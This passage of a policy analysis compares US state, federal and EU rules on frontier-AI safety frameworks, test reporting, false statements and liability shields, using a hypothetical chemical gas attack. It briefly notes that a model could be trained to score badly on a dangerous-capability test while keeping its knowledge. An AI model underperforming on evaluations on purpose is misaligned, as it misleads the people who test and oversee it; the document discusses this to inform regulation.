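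In July 2025 guidelines, the Commission said it would focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the code, and that other providers might receive more requests for information. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Act requires the Commission to consider commitments under a code when setting the amount. Signing therefore helps a provider only to the extent that the provider keeps its commitments, a condition that SB 3444's European route lacked.

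Signing the code also gives no defense against people who have suffered harm, who can still claim compensation under national law. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, will also make clear that software counts as a product.

### Following a recognized framework in Texas and Colorado

Texas and Colorado tied protection to risk-management methods written by organizations outside the developer. The best known is from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency.

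The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026, forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to do certain harmful things, such as encouraging people to hurt themselves or unlawfully discriminating against a protected group. A company has a defense if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognized framework. It also has a defense if it discovers the violation through user feedback or adversarial testing.

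This defense rewards companies for looking for problems, which partly answers the worry that liability discourages them from doing so. But it is an odd fit for rules that depend on intent, because a company rarely needs a test to learn what it intended. A company can use the defense without publishing anything. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, so the defense does not help against a private negligence suit.

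Colorado's AI Act, as the legislature passed it in 2024, dealt with discrimination by systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. A developer that met the Act's duties would have a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. Those duties included publishing a statement about its high-risk systems and how it managed the risk of discrimination, so the Act, like SB 3444, tied legal protection partly to publication. The Act also gave an affirmative defense to a company that found and cured its violation and followed NIST's framework or an equivalent.

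Both protections applied in enforcement actions by the state attorney general. In 2025 legislators postponed the Act's start to June 30, 2026, while they argued over how to revise it. The 2024 text is therefore more useful as an example of how to design a defense than as a guide to what a company can plead in Colorado now.

### Relief from state rules in the FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July 2026. The bill was at an early stage and had not received a floor vote. It would reward developers with relief from state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. TechNet's objections to SB 813 show why that might appeal to them. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the group warned that companies could face several incompatible sets of "best practices", citing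 a separate verification proposal in Ohio and a pilot program in Connecticut.

The summary from Trahan's office confusingly calls the displaced rules "new substantive obligations". The bill's targets include existing state laws, so the sponsors evidently want to displace current statutes as well as future ones.

States could still regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect minors, and decide what AI their own agencies buy. Their attorneys general could also opt in to enforce the federal duties in court, though states could no longer write such rules themselves.

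The U.S. House of Representatives bill might require less of some companies than the state rules it would replace. Under the bill, only a "large frontier developer" must publish a safety framework. To count as large, a company needs more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI-related development spending over the previous 36 months. The Illinois law, SB 315, covers large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company that earned $600 million a year and had spent $800 million on AI in three years could therefore have to publish a framework under the Illinois law but not under the House bill. If the bill replaced the state requirement, the company would no longer have to publish a framework, though it would still have to publish a federal transparency report for each new frontier model.

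Ordinary negligence suits should survive as generally applicable law, but the summary from Trahan's office doesn't mention tort suits by name, so developers could argue that such suits are barred.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a federal ban on additional state "requirements" for medical devices also barred negligence and strict liability claims over a device that regulators had approved. The Court reasoned that a damages award can impose a requirement just as a statute does. An AI developer could similarly argue that a verdict against it imposes a "substantive obligation". The clause preserving generally applicable laws weakens this argument, but some claims would be more vulnerable to it than others.

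Suppose the families in the gas attack argued that the developer should have warned the public about the model's chemistry capabilities or hired an outside auditor. The federal bill would reserve those subjects for federal law. A claim that the developer should have tested the finished model or blocked dangerous requests is further from those subjects and closer to the ordinary duty to take care.

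Preemption would also prevent the families from using a breach of a displaced Illinois reporting duty to help prove negligence. But the U.S. House of Representatives bill requires large developers to comply with their published frameworks, so the broken promise to test the finished model would probably violate federal law, and the families could offer that violation as evidence instead. They would be in about the same position as before, although the developer's lawyers could file a new motion based on preemption.

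Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released a discussion draft in June called the Great American AI Act, which already included the idea of federally licensed verification organizations. Anthropic published its own proposal the same month, alongside an essay in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for rules that "go beyond transparency". As quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the proposal would require developers to engage an independent evaluator within six months of enactment and let that evaluator publish its disagreements with the company. This requirement would apply whether or not a developer wanted legal protection.

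### The protections side by side

| Law or bill | Protection | Condition | Who checks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | Shield from suits over critical harms, except intentional or reckless ones | Publish two documents and follow the protocol until release, or use another route | A court, after the harm | Back in the Assignments Committee since May 2026 |
| RISE Act | Immunity for errors in professional use, except reckless or willful conduct | Publish a model card and specification, document limitations, update within 30 days | A court, after the harm | Introduced and sent to committee in June 2025 |
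| California SB 813, March 2025 | Affirmative defense to injury and property claims, except for intentional misconduct | Certification in force at the time of injury | A private body designated by the attorney general | Replaced by amendment |
| California SB 813, May 2025 | Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | Same, for developers only | Same | Held in committee, then dropped |
| California SB 813, final | The audit counts as relevant evidence | Voluntary audit under an identified standard | The auditor, then the court | Signed September 9, 2026 |
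| EU code of practice | An accepted way to demonstrate compliance, with no shield from suits | Sign the code and adhere to it | The European Commission | Fining powers since August 2026 |
| Texas AI law | Defense against state penalties | Discover the violation by an approved means, such as internal review while following a recognized framework | The attorney general and the court | In force since January 2026 |
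| Colorado AI Act, 2024 text | Presumption of reasonable care, or an affirmative defense, in state enforcement | Meet the Act's duties, or cure the violation and follow a recognized framework | The attorney general and the court | Passed in 2024, postponed in 2025 for revision |
| FRONTIER Act | Relief from state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | None for the individual developer, though federal duties apply | Auditors, federal officials and participating states | Introduced in July 2026 |

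## What must the reports contain?

When a law protects developers in exchange for publishing documents, those documents only have to contain what the law lists. The list in SB 3444 is about two pages long. Three state laws have longer lists and give developers no protection from lawsuits, so a legislature can evidently require this much without offering protection in return.

### Three state laws with duties and no shield

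California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). New York passed its RAISE Act in 2025, then replaced the whole text with one close to California's. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) report in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the final version takes effect on January 1, 2027, and lets a new state office write rules. The Illinois General Assembly's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, takes effect on the same day, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), but large developers have until January 1, 2028 to publish a framework.

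The three laws require any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning, to publish a transparency report when it releases the model. Only large developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, must also publish a safety framework and summarize their risk assessments.

A smaller developer's report must contain only seven items, according to the text of SB 53 in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. They are the company's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. None of these items concerns danger. If the developer in the gas attack earned $400 million a year, it could have published a lawful California report without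 mentioning chemical weapons.

This gap would have mattered in Illinois, because SB 3444 accepted compliance with another state's similar rules. A company too small to be covered by California's framework requirement can comply with California law without disclosing anything about risk. It could have argued that this compliance counted in Illinois, though a court would probably have disagreed.

None of the three laws protects developers from liability. The Illinois law and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* both provide that their duties add to those under other law and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law." The families could therefore still sue for negligence. However, the New York law preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible, in the gas case the attackers.

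Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard because developers release their models nationwide, which is fair for the largest companies. However, Illinois's SB 315 delays the framework requirement but not the transparency report duty, so throughout 2027 a large developer must summarize assessments made under a framework not yet required in Illinois. In practice, the company will already have written one to comply with California and New York law.

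### The requirements item by item

The table below compares these laws with SB 3444, the FRONTIER Act, and the safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Working groups whose chairs included Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake drafted the code. The column for the three state laws shows what large developers must do.

| Topic | SB 3444 | SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 | FRONTIER Act | EU code |
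|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | The developer's own, and how it checks whether a model has reached them | The developer's own, and how it defines and assesses them | The developer's own, subject to future federal rules | The developer's own risk tiers, with a justification |
| Test methods | High-level summary of testing procedures | How it assesses models against its thresholds | How it assesses models against its thresholds | How it ran and scored each evaluation |
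| Results | Summary | Summary | Each assessment and its results | Results, with sample inputs and outputs |
| Mitigations and their effectiveness | Both, in a high-level summary | How it applies mitigations and reviews their adequacy | How it reviews mitigations before release or internal use | Mitigations needed at each risk tier |
| Security of model weights | Yes, for unreleased models | Yes, for unreleased models | Yes, for nonpublic weights | Security measures for each risk tier |
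| Internal use | Nothing specific | How it manages the risk, plus regular confidential summaries to the state | How it decides on internal use, plus regular confidential summaries | Covers the model's whole life, including development |
| Third parties | "Whether and how" it will use them | How it uses them, and how far they took part in testing | How it uses them, and how far they took part in testing | How outside input affects decisions, plus outside evaluators' reports |
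| Incident response | How it would monitor and respond, for models it deploys itself | How it identifies and responds to incidents | How it identifies and responds to incidents | Tracking and reporting of serious incidents |
| Governance | Nothing | Internal practices that ensure it follows the framework | Internal practices that ensure it follows the framework | Who is responsible for each process |
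| Updates | How it decides that a model needs new assessments | Yearly review, with reasons for material changes | Yearly review, with reasons for material changes | Review at least every 12 months, with a log of changes |

SB 3444 is stronger than the state laws on two items. It specifically required a summary of testing procedures and of how the developer checks that its safeguards work, while the state laws leave both to be inferred from broader items. The FRONTIER Act's list refers to reviewing "such mitigation," but no earlier item requires the developer to describe any mitigation, which looks like a drafting mistake.

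SB 3444 did not require the protocol to cover the company's own conduct. The protocol did not have to name the person responsible for a safety decision or explain how the company makes sure its staff follow the rules. The broken promise in the gas attack was a failure in the company's conduct.

The texts also differ in how much detail they require. SB 3444 required a "high-level summary" of every topic in the protocol. SB 53 and SB 315 require a framework that "describes" how the developer "approaches" each topic. The New York State Senate text requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic. A single paragraph on chemical testing might satisfy California's law but not New York's, though this won't be clear until New York's new office writes rules or the state's attorney general brings a case.

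California's legislature wrote into SB 53 that the public needs "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting." The law made reporting mandatory but prescribes no standard test, common scale or format, so two companies can measure the same danger in ways that nobody can compare. SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act would at least have developers publish their summaries in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims." This would make it easier to collect claims and search for contradictions, but it would not give anyone the test records behind the claims.

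### Which dangers the documents must address

The state laws require a framework to cover a narrower set of disasters than SB 3444's legal shield would have covered. They define "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A risk involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons counts only if the model provides "expert-level assistance." Information that is already public in a similar form does not count.

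Suppose the gas attackers were novices who needed only patient, undergraduate-level help with an old recipe. A developer's California framework might not have covered such help, because it falls below expert level. SB 3444 would have shielded the developer as long as the model "materially enabled" the weapon, whatever the level of help. A developer that complied with California's law might therefore have been protected from liability in Illinois for a danger that California did not require it to examine.

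The FRONTIER Act comes closer to covering this case. Its definition replaces "expert-level assistance" with assistance "that is not publicly available," and adds cyber weapons to the list. The EU code has the broadest coverage. Signatories must assess four specified risks (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation) and follow a structured process to look for others.

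### Who decides when a model is dangerous

A law can define a disaster by a number of victims, such as 50 or 100, but a developer cannot observe deaths in a test. The developer needs a substitute measure, such as the model's score on an exam about toxic chemicals or the results of a trial in which novices attempt laboratory work with the model's help. It also needs a threshold, the result at which it will treat the model as dangerous.

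No American text in the table sets that threshold. SB 3444 referred to "thresholds used by the developer," the three state laws use nearly the same phrase, and the FRONTIER Act refers to thresholds "utilized by such developer." A company could set its threshold so that a model counts as dangerous only if it can guide a novice through every step of making nerve gas without a mistake. The company could then truthfully report that its model is below the threshold, even though an attacker might need far less help.

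The FRONTIER Act might change this later. It would require a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to issue minimum requirements for frameworks, including requirements for thresholds, within 180 days of enactment. The Under Secretary could set a score or only require every developer to choose one. The U.S. House bill also defines mitigation as acceptable if it is enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Licensed assessors would apply that test to the largest developers, but a court would struggle to apply it to a framework because it would have to weigh benefits such as faster drug research against the chance of a massacre.

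The American lists also do not require a developer to promise, as companies did in Seoul, to hold back a model that is too risky. The state laws require a developer only to describe how it reviews its assessments "as part of the decision to deploy." A framework that lets executives read the results and then decide as they see fit would meet that requirement.

SB 3444 was weaker still, requiring for each threshold "an illustrative summary of the potential actions the developer may take." The words "illustrative," "potential" and "may" each loosen the commitment. A company could list further testing, stronger filters and a delayed release as examples, do none of them, and still not break its protocol.

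Thresholds are also of little use if a developer can change them after seeing the results. SB 3444 did not specify how long before a release the protocol had to be public. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act let a developer publish its reasons for a material change up to 30 days after making it. A company could find on March 1 that its model exceeds the chemical weapons threshold, raise the threshold on March 2, release the model on March 3 and publish its reasons on April 1. It might be penalized for leaving the old framework online in the meantime, but these laws do not require it to announce the new threshold before the release.

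### What European regulators receive

The EU code also lets a developer choose its own thresholds, but it makes the choice harder to abuse. The developer must define measurable risk tiers, justify them, and describe the safeguards each tier would require. It must also estimate when it will first have a model in a higher tier than its existing models, and state its assumptions. If a company predicts that it will reach a tier in 2028 but reaches it in 2026, the regulator has reason to doubt the rest of the framework.

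The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to confirm their framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. They must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. Every update to the framework needs a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why.

The code also requires lighter tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points that the developer may define by date, amount of computing used or stage of development. A trigger at the end of training would have required the developer in the gas case to test the finished model. At least once a year, the developer must review whether it has followed its framework and record every instance in which it did not, with the reasons. In the United States, SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act assign that task to outside auditors, and the other texts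 do not assign it to anyone.

The second European document is the model report. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the developer must give it to the AI Office before the model goes on the market, and it must describe how the developer identified, analyzed and reduced the risks. The code requires much more test evidence than the American lists. The report must cover how the developer ran and scored its evaluations, how it drew out the model's abilities, and how the scores compare with people's where that comparison makes sense. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

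Those samples are useful because readers can't tell from a score alone whether the test was a good one. Suppose a model scores 20 percent on a chemistry exam. If the samples show refusals rather than wrong answers, the low score is little evidence of the model's ability in chemistry, and an attacker who gets around the refusals may get many more correct answers.

The code also requires the developer to explain why it considers the risks acceptable and what conditions would invalidate that reasoning. No American list has an equivalent requirement. A developer can comply with SB 53 by summarizing its tests and their results, without explaining how those results justify the release.

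The main drawback is that the public sees much less than the regulator. The AI Office must keep what it receives confidential, and developers have to publish only summaries of the two documents, and only where publication is necessary to deal with the risks. This is reasonable when a regulator reads the full versions, but it would have worked badly for SB 3444's European route, because no Illinois official would have received them.

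### What a court would need

If a statute bars the families from suing for negligence if the company publishes two documents, a court may have to decide years later whether the documents were complete and whether the company kept its promises. The judge will not have a chemist's expertise, so the documents must contain statements that evidence can prove true or false.

The most developed proposal for such reporting is STREAM, a standard for describing chemical and biological tests in model reports. McCaslin and colleagues published it in 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It covers what a test measures, the threat it relates to, how the developer built and graded it, which version of the model was tested, how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, the scores and their uncertainty, how people perform on the same test,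 and how the developer reached its conclusion. STREAM's first version concentrates on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. It assesses only how fully a company reports, so a report on a dangerous model could still meet the standard in full.

When legal protection depends on a report, the most basic item it must contain is the exact version of the model. A product name is not enough, because a company may change the model many times under the same name. The report could give a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if anyone alters a single weight. With that hash, the families' expert could have compared the tested files with the released ones and found the mismatch in minutes, provided the company had kept both.

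The tested system can differ from the released one even if the weights are identical. For example, a company might test a model without internet access and then sell it with a search tool. Some differences are deliberate and sensible. Testers often examine a version without refusal training to learn what the model could do for someone who defeated its safeguards. The report should list every difference and explain why the result still applies to the released system.

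Elicitation, the effort put into drawing out a model's full ability, can greatly change a test result. If a model solves a hard synthesis problem in 10 percent of attempts, testers who allow one attempt will report a success rate of about 10 percent. If they allow ten independent attempts and count any success, the rate rises to about 65 percent (1 − 0.9^10). The second figure is closer to the real danger, because an attacker who can recognize a correct answer can keep trying. Readers need to know the number of attempts, the tools and the prompts to interpret a score, so a report should include them.

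Uncertainty matters most when a score is close to the threshold. If a model answers 55 of 100 questions correctly, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true ability is about 45 to 65 percent, treating the questions as a random sample of those the testers might have chosen. A company with a threshold of 60 percent could truthfully report that the model scored below it, without mentioning that there is a good chance its true ability is above it. With 1,000 questions and the same percentage correct, the interval narrows to about 52 to 58 percent, and the company's claim becomes much stronger.

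Readers also need the results of tests that went badly, including any that crossed a threshold, crashed or that the company decided to ignore. The FRONTIER Act would come closest to requiring this, because the report would have to cover "each assessment" of catastrophic risk conducted under the framework. A company might still leave out an alarming experiment by classifying it as research rather than an assessment. That would be harder if the company published a list of planned tests before running them and then accounted for every one.

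A report should also disclose each departure from the framework, such as testing an earlier version of the model. Few companies would have volunteered this under SB 3444, because they would have lost their legal protection by admitting it.

Methods detailed enough for others to repeat the test are harder to publish. Test questions about nerve agents could help an attacker, and once they are online, later models may learn the answers in training. A sensible compromise is for the public report to give the number of questions, their source, the grading rules and a harmless example, while a regulator or auditor holds the full test.

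### Turning test results into an argument

A report can include everything on a list of required contents and still not explain why the model is safe to release. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and aviation address this problem by writing a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) proposes adapting this method to AI and describes four kinds of argument: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it from causing one, that it would behave well despite being able to cause harm, and that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe.

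The developer in the gas attack would have made an argument from inability, in three steps:

1. The model scored below the threshold on a chemical weapons test, although testers tried hard to draw out its abilities.
2. A model that scores below the threshold cannot give a novice the help needed to make a toxic gas.
3. The released model is no more capable than the one that took the test.

The actual report covered only the first step. A chemist could have challenged the second, perhaps by finding novices who succeeded with help from a low-scoring model. No evidence supported the third step, and a company that had to write it down would have had to notice this or make a false claim. For a court, the main advantage of writing out the steps, rather than summarizing results, is that the families could identify the step that failed and demand the records for it.

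A British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the plane was safe, treated the work as a paperwork exercise, and missed the danger that probably caused the fire. A developer that writes a safety case to gain legal protection has an even stronger reason to assume its system is safe. The format makes the developer's argument easier to challenge, but someone still has to do so before the release.

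### Rewriting a vague commitment

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework is a good example of a commitment that would be hard to enforce. A model reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical risk if it can give novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI commits to releasing such a model only once it has safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm.

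This is a serious commitment, and more specific than anything SB 3444 required. But a court would have trouble deciding whether OpenAI had broken it. Experts could disagree over how much help is "meaningful" and how much reduction is sufficient, and OpenAI makes both judgments in the first instance. A checkable version might read as follows, with invented numbers:

- Before each release, we will give our 400-question chemical weapons test to a copy of the final model without refusal training, allowing ten attempts per question and access to web search.
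- If the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval reaches 60 percent, we will treat the model as able to help novices.
- We will not release such a model until outside testers have spent 200 hours trying to defeat its safeguards and have obtained usable instructions for no more than one of 50 listed tasks.
- If we change the model's weights, tools or safeguards after a test, we will repeat that test before release.
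- On the day of release, we will publish the scores, the hash of the tested model and any departure from these steps.

In the gas case, suppose the earlier version scored 52 percent on this test. The interval runs from about 47 to 57 percent, so the model passes. If staff then train it for several more weeks and release it without repeating the test, they break the fourth commitment, and the families can prove it with two dates and two hashes. If the staff had repeated the test and the model had scored 58 percent, the interval would have reached about 63 percent, and the company would have had to bring in the outside testers.

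Setting a precise threshold has drawbacks. Nobody knows whether 60 percent is the right one, and a model that scores 50 percent might still help a determined attacker. A company could train its model to do badly on the 400 questions while leaving its knowledge of chemistry intact. The test will also become outdated as models improve, so the company must be able to replace it. It could do that safely by publishing the new test and its reasons for the change before running the test on the next model, rather than up to 30 days after the change.

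The larger difficulty is that SB 3444 would have left a company worse off for writing this version than for making a vague promise. A lawyer advising on the protocol would have recommended "appropriate testing" instead. A legislature that makes protection depend on adherence to a protocol therefore has to set the promise's minimum content or let a regulator set it, as the FRONTIER Act would for its own framework duty.

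## What happens if a report is false, incomplete or not followed?

Illinois SB 3444 would have required a developer on the federal route to certify to the state attorney general that its agreement with a federal agency met the bill's terms. Lying in that certification or leaving out a material fact would have been a violation, but the bill set no penalty and didn't specify who could sue. It had no such rule for other statements, including those in the protocol and the transparency report.

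A developer could still have lost its legal protection for publishing a false report. The report had to summarize the results of assessments "conducted in accordance with" the protocol, and a court could hold that an invented result does not meet that description. In the gas attack, the developer had promised in its protocol to test the finished model, but its staff tested an earlier one, so the report arguably summarized no assessment of the required kind. However, the developer would have lost only its protection, which it had already forfeited by breaking that promise. Lying about the tests added no risk under the bill, and it might have kept the families from finding out about the broken promise.

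### Who may not lie, and about what

The three state laws and the FRONTIER Act forbid false statements in broader terms.

| Law or bill | Statements covered | Must the developer know? | Maximum penalty | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 3444 | Certification of a federal agreement | Not specified | None stated | Not specified |
| California SB 53 | Any statement about catastrophic risk, its management, or compliance with the framework | No, but there is an exception for reasonable statements in good faith | $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
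| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | State attorney general |
| FRONTIER Act | Required subjects in the transparency report, plus two filings with the federal government | Yes for the transparency report, with a similar exception | $1 million per violation, and each day counts separately ($10,000 a day for a false registration) | Federal attorney general and participating state ones |

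The state laws cover a false statement wherever the company makes it, including in an interview or a blog post. The U.S. House of Representatives bill covers false statements only in certain documents: the transparency report, the report that the very largest developers must file after each outside assessment, and the registration statement in which large developers identify their owners and offices. If the bill displaced the state rules, an executive could mislead a journalist about the chemical tests without breaking the bill's rules on false statements. But the bill also forbids conveying "a false impression" in a transparency report, which would cover a misleading report made entirely of true sentences, like the one in the gas attack.

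The main weakness of the federal rule on transparency reports is the word "knowingly". If the person who wrote the report wrongly believed that staff had tested the finished model, the government would have to show that someone whose knowledge counts as the company's knew otherwise. Under the state laws, the company would have to fit the exception, which protects only statements that were both honest and reasonable. Publishing a safety claim without asking the testing team which model it had tested is probably not reasonable.

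A California State Assembly committee analysis lists California's exception among the amendments that softened SB 53, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million. New York's original act also allowed penalties of up to $10 million, according to Counsel Stack's *§ 1422 — Violations* (2026), before the legislature replaced it.

The remaining penalties are small for companies of this size. One million dollars is 0.2 percent of the $500 million revenue threshold for a "large" developer. California could treat the misleading report and the broken promise in the gas attack as two violations, for a maximum of $2 million. Under the FRONTIER Act, a misleading report that stayed online for 200 days could cost up to $200 million, if a court agreed that the violation continued for as long as the report was up.

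All three state laws forbid every frontier developer to make false statements about catastrophic risk, but their penalty clauses apply only to large developers. A developer with $400 million in revenue that lied about its chemical tests would break the law but owe no penalty under it. The FRONTIER Act's penalties would apply to any frontier developer.

A ban on false statements could also lead companies to say less. A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that staying silent about catastrophic risk is the safest way to avoid a charge of misleading anyone. This is a fair worry about interviews and research posts, which are voluntary, but a weaker one about the required documents, because a large developer can be fined for leaving out a required item.

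### Incomplete reports and broken promises

The state laws treat an incomplete document as one violation and a broken promise in the framework as another. SB 3444 would have punished neither, but a developer that missed any one of its conditions would have lost protection, even if that failure had no connection to the disaster. Suppose a company ran every chemical test it had promised but finished a promised security review two weeks after the release. Read strictly, the bill would have left the company unprotected in the gas attack lawsuit, even though the late review had nothing to do with the attack.

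A court might have excused trivial failures, but the bill gave no guidance on which ones were trivial. SB 315 is clearer about its audits, since the auditor must state whether the developer "substantially complied" and has to describe only "material deviations".

Officials also need to find out about a violation before they can punish it. In the gas attack, the engineers who tested the earlier version knew what had happened. California and Illinois law protects employees responsible for managing these risks if they report a suspected violation to the state. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that New York's law has no such protection. SB 3444 didn't have it either.

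### Enforcement so far

Of the three laws, only California's SB 53 is already in force. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated it when releasing its model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was complying. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. No penalty under SB 53 had become public by early October 2026.

The office is hiring for this kind of work. Attorney General Rob Bonta said it was "beefing up" its expertise through an AI oversight program, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. His examples were chatbots that have sexual conversations with children or tell them how to kill themselves. Investigating those cases takes different skills from checking whether a company tested the right version of a model for chemical weapons risks.

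The public cannot enforce these laws if the attorney general does nothing. The New York and Illinois laws expressly rule out private suits over violations, and in California only the attorney general can seek the penalty. Injured people can still bring an ordinary tort suit and offer the violation as evidence.

### Would consumer or securities law reach a false safety report?

Consumer-protection law probably covers a false safety report if the report was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them. The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive business practices, and a transparency report is a public statement about a product on sale, which a hospital choosing between two models might well rely on. The law is much easier to apply to a definite claim, such as "we tested the final model", than to a claim to take safety seriously. But the commission generally cannot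 fine a company for a first deceptive statement, and private citizens cannot sue under the Act.

States have their own versions. New York's attorney general can now act against a single deceptive practice, according to the National Law Review. The same law covers unfair practices, but Hinshaw's *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment to the New York FAIR Business Practices Act* reports that a later amendment removed a clause that counted serious injury to people other than consumers. The people in the railway station were not the developer's customers, so the state would do better to argue that the developer deceived its customers.

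The families would have trouble using these laws themselves. Illinois lets private people sue for consumer fraud, but its Supreme Court held in *Avery v. State Farm* (2005) that they must show they were in fact deceived. Almost none of the people attacked while waiting for a train would have read the transparency report of the model that helped the attackers.

Securities law protects investors by forbidding material misstatements in connection with buying or selling securities, including shares in a private company. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle the Securities and Exchange Commission's charges that, after a fatal crash, it had misled investors about the safety of its 737 MAX. An AI developer that raised money while its report misdescribed its tests could face similar charges. Investors who sued would have to prove that the company knew the statement was false or was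 reckless about it, and that they lost money when the truth came out.

SB 3444 could not have blocked these federal claims, because state law cannot override federal law. The claims give a developer a reason to be truthful, but any compensation would go to investors rather than the families.

### What a developer may withhold

A developer has good reason to black out some parts of a report, such as dangerous test questions or details that would help someone get around a safeguard. But it can also use redactions to hide an embarrassing result, so it matters whether the developer must explain each one and who can read the full text.

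SB 3444 let developers make "appropriate redactions" necessary to protect model security and integrity, trade secrets, and "proprietary information". A company could describe almost any unpublished test record as proprietary. It did not have to give a reason for a redaction, keep the unredacted version or show that version to anyone. If it had blacked out the date of the chemical test, readers would have seen that something was removed, but not what or why.

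The families could have argued later that the redaction was unnecessary and that the report therefore failed the bill's requirements. But to argue this well, they would have needed to know what the redacted text said.

The three state laws allow redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and must keep the removed text for five years. If a company withheld a test date as a trade secret, readers would at least learn that it had done so, and the claim would look strange enough that they might question it.

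None of these laws requires a developer to send the state an unredacted framework or transparency report. In Illinois, the outside auditor will be able to see the full versions from 2028, but SB 315 gives state officials only a redacted copy of the auditor's report, even if they ask for more. If the developer had redacted the test date, the auditor could discover the problem, but the official who can fine the company would read a version without the date.

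The FRONTIER Act would go further by requiring a developer to explain each redaction, keep the removed text for at least five years, and send an unredacted copy to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could also set standards for the explanations. In assessments by licensed verification organizations, the federal attorney general or a participating state's attorney general could challenge a redaction as too broad, and the Under Secretary would have to review it within 30 days.

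The weakness here is the grounds for redaction. The House bill also lets developers redact their "risk-prevention mechanisms", so a company could keep from the public much of what it does to prevent a gas attack. That is tolerable if the Under Secretary's staff read the full version, but the bill requires them to review incident reports and not transparency reports.

The retention period is also short for a model that people may use for many years. If attackers used such a model six years after its release, the developer could lawfully have deleted the redacted text a year earlier.

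### Changing a promise before breaking it

A developer that expects to break its safety framework can often rewrite it instead, and openly weakening the framework is neither violating it nor lying about it. A comment quoted in Fortune describes SB 53 as letting a company follow a safety plan of its choice, "changing it as needed, but not violating or lying about it."

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, effective February 24, 2026, dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic first published the policy, a voluntary safety framework, in 2023. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on regular risk reports and a published roadmap of planned safety work.

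Anthropic argued that if one careful company stops while others carry on, the less careful ones take the lead and the public may be no safer. Critics replied that competitive pressure is the most likely reason for a company to ignore a danger, so a promise with an exception for close competition doesn't bind the company when people most need it to.

Anthropic's argument gives some reason not to pause alone, but it is a poor reason for the public to grant legal protection in return for such promises, because critics are right that the promises may not last. Anthropic did make the change openly, as the disclosure laws require. Because it has a separate framework for complying with SB 53, the episode did not test how California would treat a weakened promise.

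Under SB 3444, the effect of a change like this would have depended on its timing. The developer had to adhere to "that safety and security protocol" before release, and the bill did not specify which protocol applied if there were two. Suppose a company's protocol promises to stop training any model that crosses a chemical weapons threshold. A model crosses it in April, but the company keeps training, deletes the promise in June and releases the model in July. If a court looks only at the July protocol, the company has kept every promise in it. If the court holds the company to each version for the time it was in force, the company broke its promise in April.

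The second reading is more sensible, since otherwise a developer could cure any breach by deleting the promise. But that reading would not help if the company had deleted the promise in March, before the model crossed the threshold. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act would require a justification within 30 days in either case, and it might be enough for the company to say that it had changed its mind about pausing. None of these laws lets an official reject a change for weakening the framework, although future federal rules might set minimum content that a framework must keep.

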